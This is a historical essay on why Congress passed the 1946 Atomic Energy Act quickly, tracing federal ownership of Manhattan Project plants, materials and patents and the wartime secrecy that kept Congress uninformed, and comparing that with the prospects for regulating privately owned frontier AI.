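# Government ownership and the quick passage of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, compared with frontier AI

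## What did Congress pass in 1946, and what is the claim about it?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic energy in the United States under a civilian commission and federal ownership. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Many writers call it the McMahon Act, after Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who introduced it. It barred companies and private citizens from owning either the material that makes a bomb explode or any plant able to make that material in quantity. Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

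One explanation for the quick passage is that Congress had an unusually simple job. The federal government already owned the plants, the materials and most of the know-how. The work had been secret, and no private industry stood to lose. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them, is different because private companies build the models and sell access to them. If Congress moved fast in 1946 mainly because it was deciding what to do with federal property, we can infer little from its speed about how fast it would move on AI.

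### The project that needed a law

From 1942, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Major General Leslie Groves commanded it. The project separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford, Washington State, and designed and assembled weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Companies such as the chemical manufacturer DuPont operated plants under contract. The Nuclear Museum counts sites in thirteen states. The public learned of the project on 6 August 1945 from a White House statement that the Air & Space Forces Association reprints in *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (2006).

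The project rested on the government's war powers, and the war was over within weeks. In a message to Congress on 3 October 1945 (Truman Library, 1945), Truman wrote that those powers had been adequate for a war project and that Congress now had to decide what to do with the plants and the people. The people were the more urgent problem. Many of those who kept the plants running were preparing to leave, he wrote, often because nobody could tell them what national policy would be.

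Because the government owned the atomic project, each month without a law harmed the government itself. The Department of Energy's online history of the Manhattan Project describes how Groves at first tried to "hold the line" until a civilian commission took over, which he expected to happen soon. By early 1946 he had given that up and was making long-range plans himself. The operating contracts at the major sites were running out, and he extended all of them into 1947 except the one at Hanford, where DuPont insisted on withdrawing and General Electric replaced it. So many experienced scientists left Los Alamos that the Army concluded the laboratory could no longer, at least for a time, keep the plutonium bomb ready for use. At Hanford the graphite cores of the three reactors were swelling, so in March 1946 the Army put one reactor on standby and cut the power of the other two to make them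 last.

### From Hiroshima to the transfer

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event | Days since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima | – | 0 |
| 3 October 1945 | Representative May and Senator Johnson introduce the War Department's bill | 58 | 58 |
| 20 December 1945 | Senator McMahon introduces S. 1717 | 78 | 136 |
| 1 June 1946 | The Senate passes S. 1717 by voice vote | 163 | 299 |
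| 20 July 1946 | The House of Representatives passes it, 265–79 | 49 | 348 |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs it | 12 | 360 |
| 1 January 1947 | The Atomic Energy Commission takes over the Manhattan Project | 153 | 513 |

The first of the two bills in the table, the May-Johnson bill, came from the War Department and was named after Andrew May of Kentucky and Edwin Johnson of Colorado, who introduced it on the day of Truman's message. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a historians' note on the statute (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018), explains that Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power over the technology. The McMahon bill, S. 1717, replaced it and became the Act 224 days after its introduction.

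Committee work took up most of that time. McMahon chaired the Senate's special committee on atomic energy, which held hearings through the winter, and he submitted its report to accompany S. 1717 (1946) on 19 April, 120 days after he had introduced the bill. TIME reported that the Senate debated the bill and passed it in a little more than two hours, by voice vote, in which members call out aye or no and individual votes aren't recorded. The House took longer. Its Military Affairs Committee kept the bill until 10 July, when May submitted the House report (1946), and the full House then amended it. A conference committee of members from both chambers had to reconcile the two texts. It reported on 25 July and both chambers accepted the result the next day, according to a press dispatch, *United States Action*, in Papers Past, the New Zealand newspaper archive.

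### What the Act did

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress first acknowledged that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that any law on it would need revision. It then set up a system of public control about as complete as a law can create.

The Act centred on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency of five full-time members whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A committee of nine civilians advised the Commission on science. A Military Liaison Committee represented the Army and Navy. If it objected to a Commission action, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the objection to the president for a final decision.

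The ownership clauses cover what Congress called fissionable material, meaning plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the Commission judged able to release substantial energy through a nuclear chain reaction. The Commission took title to all such material, "now or hereafter produced". A hospital or university could hold and use some, but could not own it. The Commission also became the sole owner of every facility for producing fissionable material, except research equipment too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private firms could still run the plants, as DuPont and General Electric had done, but only as contractors subject to frequent inspection. Other federal agencies, including the War Department, could not own the material or the facilities either, because Congress defined the "person" barred from ownership to include every agency except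 the Commission.

Congress used licences to control parts of the industry that the Commission did not own. Uranium and thorium ore remained private property in the ground (except on public land, where Congress reserved it for the United States), but once it was mined, nobody could transfer or export it without a licence. Nobody could build equipment for producing fissionable material without one either. The Act also allowed licences for private industrial uses, such as power stations, but the procedure was slower. The Commission first had to report to Congress, through the president, on the social, economic and international effects of the proposed use. Congress then had to be in session for ninety days before the Commission could issue any licence, which gave it time to intervene. If a licence might help someone build a monopoly, the Commission had to refuse it or attach conditions to prevent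 that.

The Act went furthest in controlling information. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data the Commission decided it could safely publish. The definition applied regardless of where the data came from, so a physicist who worked out a weapon design alone, with no government money or access to government files, would have produced Restricted Data. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. The Act also ended private ownership of patents on atomic weapons and on the production of fissionable material.

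Finally, Congress created a permanent Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the field. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

Much of the argument about why the law passed so easily is based on section 9. In it, Congress told the president to transfer to the Commission everything the United States already owned in the field: materials, weapons, plants, patents, contracts and technical information, plus any other Manhattan Project property he chose to include. A transfer between two federal agencies takes nothing from a private owner. Where Congress did expect to take private property, it promised "just compensation" and let dissatisfied owners sue for more. Those promises apply to the clauses on fissionable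 material, ore, land and patents, which roughly shows where private interests lay.

### The claim, and what "easy" means in it

Put as conditions, the claim is that the Act passed easily because three things were true in 1945 and 1946:

1. Federal ownership: the government already owned the plants, the materials and most of the know-how.
2. Secrecy: the work had gone on out of sight, so there was no market in it and few outsiders knew enough to hold a position on it.
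3. No private stakeholders: no company, investor, inventor or user had property or income that the law could reduce or increase.

These are separate conditions, even though the first two helped to bring about the third. A government can own a plant while a contractor earns money from it and hopes for more. According to the Department of Energy, when General Electric took over Hanford, its contract included a government-owned laboratory near its home plant in Schenectady, New York, where it could pursue atomic power. The company therefore had commercial hopes in 1946 in the field that Congress was closing. Uranium miners and patent holders also had something at stake. Strictly speaking, then, the condition that there were no private stakeholders is false. A weaker version may still hold, that no established private industry existed whose business the law would take away.

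"Easy" needs the same care, because it can mean fast, little contested or far-reaching, and the evidence differs for each.

Creating a new federal agency, a new property regime and a new law of secrecy in 360 days looks quick, but that judgement depends on the comparison, and people at the time had a different one in mind. Truman asked for prompt action in October 1945, and in February 1946 he was still asking for a law "with utmost speed" in a letter to McMahon (Truman Library, 1946). He signed the Act 302 days after his first request, and the laboratories lost staff while he waited. Wellerstein and Kelly describe the same months as nearly a year of negotiation and drafts.

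Few dispute that the Act was far-reaching. Truman conceded in his October message that his proposals might seem "drastic and far reaching". In his February letter he openly used the word monopoly, and argued that its disadvantages were small compared with the danger of letting anyone but the government own or produce the material. After the Senate voted, *Atomic Power*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past, described the measure as a government monopoly bill and noted that both parties had sponsored it.

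The description "little contested" is doubtful, or at least needs narrowing. The voice vote in the Senate suggests calm, but the first bill had already failed by then, and in the House 79 members, more than a fifth of those voting, opposed the second. The *Evening Star* reported in *Industrial Uses* (1946) that one House amendment, to strike out the sharing of information on industrial uses with other nations, passed by only 99 votes to 94. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a short official history, calls the debate over military or civilian control "sometimes bitter". Federal control itself seems to have been much less divisive. McMahon had introduced an earlier bill by 7 September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, and the *Evening Post* reported in *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) that it placed atomic energy under the federal government and banned private exploitation. The May-Johnson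 bill, parts of which the scientists disliked, would also have created a federal commission with broad power to acquire property and run plants. The defensible claim is therefore that Congress acted fast, went far, and argued little about whether the government should own the field.

### Two predictions

People who think that societies do learn to manage dangerous technologies sometimes point to the quick law of 1946, and atomic-energy law in general has become a model in arguments about AI. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), an article in *The National Interest* by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a policy institute, credits that body of law with letting the United States commercialise nuclear technology safely, and calls for clear, centralised federal rules for AI. Its model is the 1954 revision, which let private companies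 into the industry. The 1946 Act, by contrast, is evidence that a legislature can quickly reorganise what its government already owns, if the claim about it is right. It would then be little evidence of whether a legislature can quickly restrain an industry that its government does not own.

One law's passage isn't enough to establish what caused it, because other conditions in 1946 could also explain it. The country had just won a war, the bomb was new and frightening, and the project was falling apart because there was no policy for it. Still, the claim has implications that the historical record could contradict.

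If the absence of private stakeholders made the law easy to pass, then the clauses that did affect private interests, on patents, ore and industrial licences, should have been the most contested. The clauses that only moved federal property from the Army to the Commission should have met little opposition. This is a demanding test, because the best-known quarrel of the year was over the role of the military, in which no company's income was at stake. A milder test would require only that, among the economic clauses, opposition rose with the size of the private interest. Passing it would prove less, because the hardest part of the law might still have had nothing to do with property.

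The claim also implies that later atomic laws should have been harder to pass once companies had a stake in them. That difficulty has to be measured, for example by the time from introduction to signature, the margin of the votes, or the number of attempts. The 1954 revision of the Act offers at least a hint of it, because the Senate at first rejected the conference report by 48 votes to 41, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The first test compares clauses within the 1946 Act, which all faced the same Congress in the same mood. By 1954, however, the Soviet Union had the bomb and a different president was in office, so passage could have been harder that year for reasons other than the companies.

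## What did the federal government own when the war ended?

If Congress in 1946 was mainly deciding what to do with federal property, the government must have owned most of the atomic energy field. It did own most of the plants and bomb material, but much less of the uranium ore. By the end of the war it had claimed thousands of inventions, but some of the most important belonged to others.

### Plants

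In the White House statement of 6 August 1945, Truman said that the project had cost two billion dollars, that it had employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction, and that more than 65,000 were still operating the plants. Oak Ridge took more than half of the money because it housed the huge plants that separated uranium 235, and Hanford took the second-largest share. Time's *How to Make a Buck* priced Hanford's plutonium plant at $350 million. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, an agreement between the government and DuPont, lists the plant's three reactors, a factory for uranium fuel, and two very large chemical works to recover the plutonium. Los Alamos was a laboratory and cost far less than either Oak Ridge or Hanford.

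The Army acquired the land for all three sites. It chose Tennessee for the area's electricity supply. By the end of 1942 Groves had decided that the Tennessee site was too close to towns for full-scale reactors, which might spread radioactive material in an accident, so the Army acquired a second site at Hanford, beside the Columbia River. If owners refused to sell, the Army could condemn their land and leave a court to settle the price. At Los Alamos, the government already owned most of the land.

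Companies built and ran most of this property, usually on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Under these, the government repays what the company spends and adds a fee agreed in advance, so the company can't earn more by spending more. The company puts none of its own capital into the plant and has no claim to it afterwards. A wartime letter contract in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a small example. The contractor was to buy or make certain facilities "for the Government's account". If the two sides failed to agree on a full contract by 15 March 1944, the government would repay the contractor's costs, up to $100,000, and the arrangement would end.

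DuPont's terms are the best documented, because the government published them in 1945 in the physicist Henry Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Groves approached the company's president, Walter Carpenter, in late 1942. DuPont had no experience of nuclear physics and already had about as much war work as it could handle. It accepted because Groves said that the president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff all considered the work of the utmost importance, and that no other firm was nearly as well qualified. DuPont refused any profit or patent rights. In return, it asked for the fullest possible protection against losses, since nobody could predict the hazards. The contract reimbursed all costs and set the fee at one dollar. It also gave DuPont allowances for overheads, but the company had to return whatever it did not spend.

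DuPont had its own reasons for these terms. According to Hagley's guide to the *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders feared new accusations of profiteering. Carpenter said the company did not want to stay in the atomic weapons business after the war. According to the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), Groves sent a letter of intent on 1 December 1942, and the formal contract came later. The government was so slow to close the contract that, as *Time* reported, DuPont received its dollar only shortly before it signed up to build the hydrogen-bomb plant.

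Few contractors were eager to have no financial stake. Union Carbide, for example, took a normal fee for running the gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter isotope through slightly faster. A company working for a fee would lose income if the work stopped, but it had much less to lose if the work continued under a different federal agency. The 1946 Act transferred the Army's contracts to the Commission along with the plants.

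The government did not own the factories of the many companies that supplied the sites. In a construction appendix, the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, counted about 47,500 purchase orders for Hanford, worth roughly $147.6 million, some placed at the site and others from DuPont's base in Wilmington. The main contractors also hired subcontractors. A September 1943 document held by the Department of Energy shows, for example, that the University of Chicago hired the Wolverine Tube Division of a Michigan copper company. Such firms had their own plants, patents and customers, but they made parts and materials, and none could have produced plutonium or enriched uranium with what it owned.

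### Materials

The government owned practically all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, because only its plants could make them in quantity. Before those plants were built, plutonium was so scarce that, according to Smyth's report, the engineers planning the first full-scale works had to rely on chemical studies of half a milligram. No company had built up a stock that the Act could take away. When Congress gave the Commission title to all fissionable material, including whatever anyone might make later, it closed off a business that nobody had yet entered.

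Companies owned the uranium mines, however. People had mined the ore long before the war, mainly for the radium and vanadium that occur with it. The richest mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, belonged to the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut Katanga. The company shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to New York for safety in 1940, and the Army bought this stock in 1942. The Army also bought from Eldorado, which mined at Great Bear Lake in northern Canada. In the United States it bought uranium from the vanadium companies of the Colorado Plateau, partly by having them reprocess their discarded waste. One of these companies was a subsidiary of Union Carbide, which therefore had an interest in both mining and enriching uranium.

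Most of the wartime uranium came from the Congo, where Congress had no authority, so the US government secured it by contract and diplomacy. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy uranium and thorium abroad, and the Belgian government in exile gave them first claim on the Congo's output. Union Minière still owned the mine. The Canadian government took over Eldorado the same year and became the owner of its mine.

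Federal ownership resumed once the ore reached the United States. According to a later account of the Harshaw Chemical company in NRC files, the government operated plants for refining uranium oxide at Mallinckrodt, Linde Air Products and DuPont, first under the Manhattan District and then under the AEC. The private interest in materials was therefore mostly in deposits in the ground, and the government had been almost the only buyer of ore since 1942. A law requiring a federal licence to transfer mined ore changed less for a mine owner in 1946 than it would have in 1939, although it ended any hope of selling to competing bidders.

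### Control through patents

Know-how is harder to own than a plant because the people who have it can leave. The government's main way to own know-how was to claim the inventions. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, so whoever held the patents on reactors and separation plants could decide, at least in law, who could build them.

The government owned very little at first. Manhattan District (1946), the patent volume of the Army's internal history of the project, reports that the Navy and the National Bureau of Standards paid for early experiments at Columbia University under contracts that gave the government only licences to use the results. The scientists on the government's first uranium committee had signed no agreement about inventions. They later assigned their inventions to the government without payment, but at the end of 1946 the government was still negotiating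 with some of their assistants.

From 1940 the research came under a civilian defence committee and then the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime science agency that the engineer Vannevar Bush directed. The choice between the OSRD's two standard patent clauses determined who would own the field.

Under the long form, the contractor reported every invention it made under the contract and chose whether to apply for a patent. If it applied, it owned the patent. The government received a free, irrevocable, non-exclusive licence for military and national defence purposes, and the contractor could sell the same invention to others. The government could take title to an invention only if the contractor chose not to file. Under the short form, a government contracting officer had "sole power" to decide whether anyone would file and who would own the result. His judgement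 was final, and the contractor had to make its employees sign any necessary papers.

In the summer of 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt directed the government to control as much of the project as possible through patents. The long form made that impossible because it left ownership with companies and universities. The OSRD's lawyers therefore went back to the contractors and replaced it with the short form, retroactive to the start of each contract. A federal officer could then decide who owned an invention that a company had thought was its own in 1941. Companies accepted this more readily than one might expect because the work was secret, they depended on the government for money and information, and they could often keep something of value outside atomic energy.

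When the Army took over most of the contracts, the patent office adapted the short form to the kind of work. The lawyers called atomic energy the "infield" and every other use the "outfield". The table lists the terms found in Manhattan District records.

| Type of work | Who got title | What the contractor kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any research, on the old long form | The contractor, if it chose to file | Ownership, subject to the government's defence licence |
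| Basic research, on the short form | The government, in the normal case | Nothing as of right |
| Production with substantial research | The government, in the normal case | At least a non-exclusive licence in the outfield |
| Production with some development | The government, in the normal case | At least the only licence in the outfield, with the right to sublicense |
| Standard goods | No transfer of title | Its own inventions |

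A chemical company that improved a pump for Oak Ridge could therefore still profit from its use in oil refineries, while the government held exclusive rights to its atomic use. This division probably did much to keep the companies content, since many of them already sold pumps and nobody was making money from atomic energy in 1943.

Captain Robert Lavender, a retired naval officer and patent lawyer, ran the system. Consultants had to agree to assign their inventions before they received any information about the project, and soldiers and federal employees were under the same obligation. Lavender's staff reviewed the contracts between companies and their workers, and searched more than 6,300 laboratory notebooks for unreported inventions. A contractor got its final payment only after his patent office certified that the contractor had met all its obligations. To be certified, the contractor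 had to state that it had searched its notebooks and reports.

By 31 December 1946, the day before the AEC took over, the office had docketed 5,600 inventions in 493 classes and approved 2,100 of them for filing. It was administering patent terms in 2,424 contracts, 1,390 with prime contractors and 1,034 with subcontractors.

The number of applications is less certain. Wellerstein writes in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that the 5,600 reports led to some 2,100 applications to the US Patent Office. The Army's history gives that figure for inventions approved for filing and a lower one for applications actually filed. The surviving copy is blurred, but the only reading of the lower figure whose parts add up is 1,765, made up of 1,250 applications in the United States, 257 in England and 258 in Canada. The foreign applications covered inventions for which the government had also applied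 in the United States, so about 1,250 inventions, some 60 per cent of those approved, had reached the US Patent Office by the end of 1946. Wellerstein's 2,100 is best read as the number approved for filing, of which about 850 had not yet been filed.

Those applications gave the government less power than the same number of patents would have. The Commissioner of Patents put almost all of them under secrecy orders, and under American law a secret application cannot become a patent until the government releases the information in it. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard's application on the nuclear reactor, which the government filed in December 1944, became a patent in May 1955. Until then the government could not sue anyone for infringement. The application did secure an early filing date, so a rival who later claimed the same invention would probably lose. In 1946, however, secrecy was the main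 thing keeping outsiders away from the inventions.

### Exceptions for DuPont and General Electric

At Hanford, DuPont refused to take patents, report inventions or do any of the work of a patent lawyer. The government owned whatever DuPont's engineers invented there, but it had to find the inventions itself. DuPont also let its employees sign a patent application only after someone from the University of Chicago had certified that the idea was theirs and not a Chicago scientist's. Chicago's physicists had designed much of the process, and Lavender later told a Senate committee that DuPont did not want anyone to think it was going to "grab" their patents. On its other contracts, DuPont accepted the standard clauses.

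In negotiating three contracts, General Electric (GE) asked that the government own only inventions that controlled the project or were important to it, and that GE have a licence to use them for other purposes. GE would own all other inventions and license them to the government. The company later accepted the standard clauses in those contracts, but some of its contracts for quantity production, which involved only minor development work, kept the original wording.

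Several of the Army's area engineers also copied the clause into other companies' contracts by mistake, thinking it had become standard. Lavender's office discovered this late. It let a contract stand if it found that the contractor had invented nothing, and at the end of 1946 it was still renegotiating some of the rest. Three other contracts still had the long form because they continued work begun outside the atomic project, and two foreign companies had special terms.

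None of these exceptions left a company in control of an important part of the field. GE's was the most serious, because someone had to decide which inventions were "of importance" and the company had a reason to interpret that phrase narrowly. But the clause gave the government title to inventions that were clearly important, and a licence even to those whose importance was unclear. Apart from these exceptions, the system had worked as Roosevelt intended.

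### Inventions from before the contracts

The larger gaps in government ownership concerned work that people had done before they signed a contract. The government could use a contract to claim inventions made under it, but could not easily claim earlier discoveries, such as those made in Rome in 1934 or at Berkeley in early 1941. The project depended on several discoveries from those years.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, applied for a British patent on the idea of a neutron chain reaction in 1934. The idea was speculative because nobody had yet discovered that uranium could split. He later did early work on reactors with Fermi at Columbia University. According to Turchetti's *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (2006), a military administrator asked Szilard to file for a patent in December 1942, two days after the first reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago. Szilard first wanted to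 know the policy on inventions that he and his colleagues had made and disclosed before the government began supporting them.

Szilard wanted money, but according to Wellerstein he also hoped that owning the reactor would give him some influence over how the Army ran the project. Groves told him to assign his rights or leave. Szilard decided that he would have no influence from outside, and he signed. He accepted his expenses and the customary one dollar as payment, while insisting that the chain-reaction patent itself was worth much more. Wellerstein argues that the patent programme was meant partly to stop scientists and contractors from using their inventions to influence policy in this way.

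The plutonium patents were harder to obtain. Glenn Seaborg, Emilio Segrè, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl had done most of their fundamental work on plutonium at Berkeley before they came under an OSRD contract, so the government did not automatically own the results. The inventors wanted the rights, and Bush wanted them for the government. The Regents of the University of California, the university's governing board, thought the university had a share in them, although only a couple of the Regents were allowed to know what the patents were about. The dispute lasted a decade. In 1955 the AEC's patent compensation board awarded each inventor $100,000, which Wellerstein considers good money for the time but far less than the patents would have brought in a commercial market.

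While Congress was writing the Act, nobody could say for certain who owned the chemistry used at Hanford, but the plant kept running.

In Fermi's case, the patent was already in force. He and his colleagues in Rome had found in 1934 that neutrons cause far more nuclear reactions if they first pass through a substance, such as paraffin, that slows them down. They applied for an American patent in 1935 and received it in July 1940. It belonged to the company of Gabriello Giannini, a former student of Fermi's who was trying to sell licences. Hanford's reactors depended on slowing neutrons, so the government had built them around a principle covered by a private company's patent, without buying the patent or paying for a licence.

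Fermi and his co-inventor Segrè asked for an offer in early 1944. They met Lavender at Los Alamos in July but reached no agreement. They could not tell Giannini why the patent had suddenly become valuable without disclosing the project. Giannini worked it out after Hiroshima, and in October 1945 he and Bush agreed on a price of about $900,000, but no payment followed. The inventors' lawyer offered to settle for $450,000 in June 1946. Seven weeks later Truman signed the Act, and the claim passed to a Commission that did not yet have a procedure for it.

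The Commission was less generous than Bush had been. In 1949 its lawyer, Bennett Boskey, denied that the method was essential to producing fissionable material or that the patent covered the basic process behind the bomb. He also objected that some of the inventors were Italian citizens and that Fermi sat on the Commission's own advisory committee. In 1950 Giannini sued for $10 million, a figure that dismayed Fermi. Within weeks another of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, defected to the Soviet Union, and the claimants' position collapsed. They settled for $300,000 in 1953, and each inventor except Pontecorvo received about $28,000 after tax.

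*A contentious business* (Turchetti, 2009) counts 38 cases before the compensation board between 1950 and 1976, of which only the slow-neutron and plutonium claims succeeded. In 1959, four scientists who had worked on gaseous diffusion asked through an association for 3 per cent of the value of all the uranium 235 produced in the United States, or 6 per cent of the capital value of the plants, but the board refused. It also rejected a claim based on patents for producing energy by splitting uranium, which the physicist Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues had sought in France before the war.

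The successful claims came to $700,000, if four inventors shared equally in the plutonium award. That is about one three-thousandth of the $2 billion the project had cost by August 1945. This comparison understates the private interest, because the board set the awards and the claimants had little bargaining power. A 3 per cent royalty on uranium 235 would have been worth far more. Still, all these people were asking for money. The government used the inventions during and after the war without waiting for their owners' consent, and patent holders could realistically hope for compensation at most.

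Inventors' right to payment was hard to enforce because secrecy left them little means of proving what they were owed. Lavender told the Senate's atomic energy committee in February 1946 that an inventor who rejected the government's award could go to the Court of Claims, but would be unable to get from the government the facts about the equipment that used his invention.

### What the engineers knew

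In theory, a patent describes an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Running Hanford took a great deal of knowledge that no patent contained, such as how to seal uranium in metal cans to keep the cooling water from corroding it. Smyth calls this one of the reactors' most difficult problems. The people who learned to solve such problems worked for DuPont, GE, Union Carbide and the universities.

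DuPont lent many of its key technical staff to the University of Chicago and to the pilot plant in Tennessee, partly to train them for Hanford. When the company withdrew in 1946, the government kept the reactors, but DuPont's engineers were free to leave. Four years later, the AEC needed new reactors to make material for hydrogen bombs and went back to DuPont, even though the government already owned every relevant patent that DuPont's staff had produced at Hanford. According to the American Institute of Physics' history centre, the company's Explosives Department designed the plant on the Savannah River in South Carolina and had all five reactors operating by 1955, for its costs plus one dollar a year.

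Lavender's own clauses reflected the limits of federal ownership here. A contracting officer could let a company keep rights in an invention that came from know-how the company had brought with it. Outside atomic energy, companies that supplied skilled operators got better terms for the same reason. The knowledge also spread into ordinary manufacturing, and the Nuclear Museum traces many production processes in use today to the Manhattan Project.

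### How complete was the monopoly?

When the war ended, the federal government had almost complete control over who could build a bomb, which was what mattered most to Congress. Nobody else could make fissionable material, because that took a plant on the scale of Hanford or Oak Ridge. The government's legal ownership of the ideas was much less complete, and inventors could ask for compensation, but no patent holder could stop it from making the material. A mining company could refuse to sell, although it would have had trouble finding another customer. The government also had no monopoly on knowing how to run the plants. Engineers could resign, and enough resignations would have done serious damage, which is why Truman was so worried about staff in October 1945.

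The government owned most of the wartime inventions and had first call on most of the people with the know-how, so it is slightly inaccurate to say that it owned "most of the know-how." The argument about Congress still holds, because an engineer's skill gave his employer an interest in future contracts rather than a business that a law could confiscate. The Act's patent section did affect the inventors, but there were few of them.

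The government owned the plants because only it would pay for them, but it might not have owned the inventions. Until the summer of 1942, some of the main research contracts let companies and universities keep their patents, as defence research contracts often did. Roosevelt's directive changed that more than three years before anyone introduced a bill. The government argued over patents with GE, Szilard and the Regents of the University of California in private offices, under wartime powers, and it could threaten to exclude anyone who disagreed. If the earlier terms had remained in force, several large companies might have come to Congress in the autumn of 1945 owning patents on the bomb plants, much as AI companies now own their models. This earlier bargaining, done out of sight of Congress and on terms very favourable to the government, was part of the reason the Act passed so easily in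 1946.

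## How did wartime secrecy affect the making of the law?

Congress had paid for the bomb plants, but almost none of its members knew what the plants were for until August 1945. In March 1942 President Roosevelt had demanded "absolute secrecy" for the work, and over the next three years officials came to read this as an order to hide the project's existence. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that they feared Congress in particular because it could have stopped the project by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate, while the Germans probably couldn't have stopped it even if they had found out about it.

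### Hiding the money

In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) described how the War Department funded the project. The money came from general appropriations for the Army's Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised. When the department needed more, its officials met the House subcommittee on military appropriations in closed session, mentioned the project in general terms, and said it was the reason for the large requests. Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, testified off the record.

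A few leaders knew more because Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had discussed the project with the Speaker of the House and others in about early 1944. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders had the money hidden in larger appropriations bills and told other members that it was for the war and could not be questioned. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress approved $800 million for the project this way in 1944 alone.

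By February 1945 the project was becoming hard to keep secret. It employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. The Senate committee on war spending, which Truman chaired before he became vice president, had earlier decided to visit Hanford. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry. Truman, who later signed the Atomic Energy Act as president, was among the legislators who had not been told what the project was.

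Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to put off. Patterson had talked him out of visiting the project a year earlier. On 23 February 1945, Engel wrote to Stimson that scientists had reportedly persuaded the president to support "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would supposedly keep Berlin burning for a year. He found such stories far-fetched. Wellerstein recounts that Engel threatened to attack the project's budget and repeat the rumours in public unless someone told him what was going on.

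The next day Patterson and Groves met Engel and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Vannevar Bush and other highly qualified people supported it and some of the most capable companies in the country were doing the work. He also told Engel that dictating such a letter to a stenographer had been indiscreet. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson, along with a visit by two senators and two congressmen whom the leaders would choose for their discretion. He had to settle the matter within days, because the project's money depended on a bill the House was about to debate. Engel eventually gave way.

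Historians have long known the outline of this story. When the *New York Times* presented it as a discovery in January 2024, the historian Barton Bernstein objected that the article contained errors and ignored decades of scholarship, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024). Patterson's memorandum is more reliable than the article because he was asking for the money himself and writing privately to his superior.

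Because of wartime secrecy, legislators spent most of the war approving money for a field they had never debated. When they had to write a law on atomic energy, they had no committee with experience of the subject and no body of testimony to consult. By then, the executive branch had been working on a law for a year.

### A bill ready before Hiroshima

In July 1944 Bush, James Conant and Irvin Stewart wrote a proposal for legislation to control atomic energy. Conant, the president of Harvard University, had helped Bush direct the wartime research. He gave the proposal to Stimson that September, but nobody turned it into a bill until the following summer. In May 1945 Stimson set up a secret group of officials and scientists to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. It was called the Interim Committee because its members expected Congress to create a permanent body. In June the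 committee asked one of its members, George Harrison, to have a bill drafted, and he recruited two lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury.

Royall and Marbury proposed a commission of nine part-time members, four of them military officers, with an administrator and a deputy to run its daily business. The commission could acquire property, operate plants, conduct research and regulate every form of atomic energy. Its members would serve indefinite terms, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. The lawyers wanted experts to run the field with as little political interference as possible.

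The Interim Committee reviewed this draft on 19 July 1945, three days after the first bomb test and 18 days before Hiroshima (Interim Committee, 1945). Four of its eight members attended, along with Groves, the draft's two authors and two lawyers from the Manhattan District. Nobody from Congress or the companies that ran the plants was there.

The participants still disagreed about the military's role on the commission. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall defended the military seats partly because he thought Congress would pass the bill more promptly if the commission's membership reflected the military importance of the field. Harrison suggested that a separate military board would protect the services well enough, especially if the president could hand the whole field to the military in an emergency. Groves wanted some members to have military experience, though they need not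 represent the Army or Navy.

Conant also worried about the commission's "sweeping powers" over research. He asked for a measurable limit below which university laboratories could work freely, and Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested basing it on how much energy an experiment released. Bush thought the secrecy clause was too broad. He wanted the law to permit publication of anything that did not endanger national security, and the others generally agreed that the country might lose its lead if it restricted publication too tightly. They asked the lawyers to revise the draft accordingly.

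The committee preferred to keep part of the wartime arrangement for spending. It agreed that the commission should answer to the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, but that it could exempt some spending from detailed accounting by certifying that the national interest required it.

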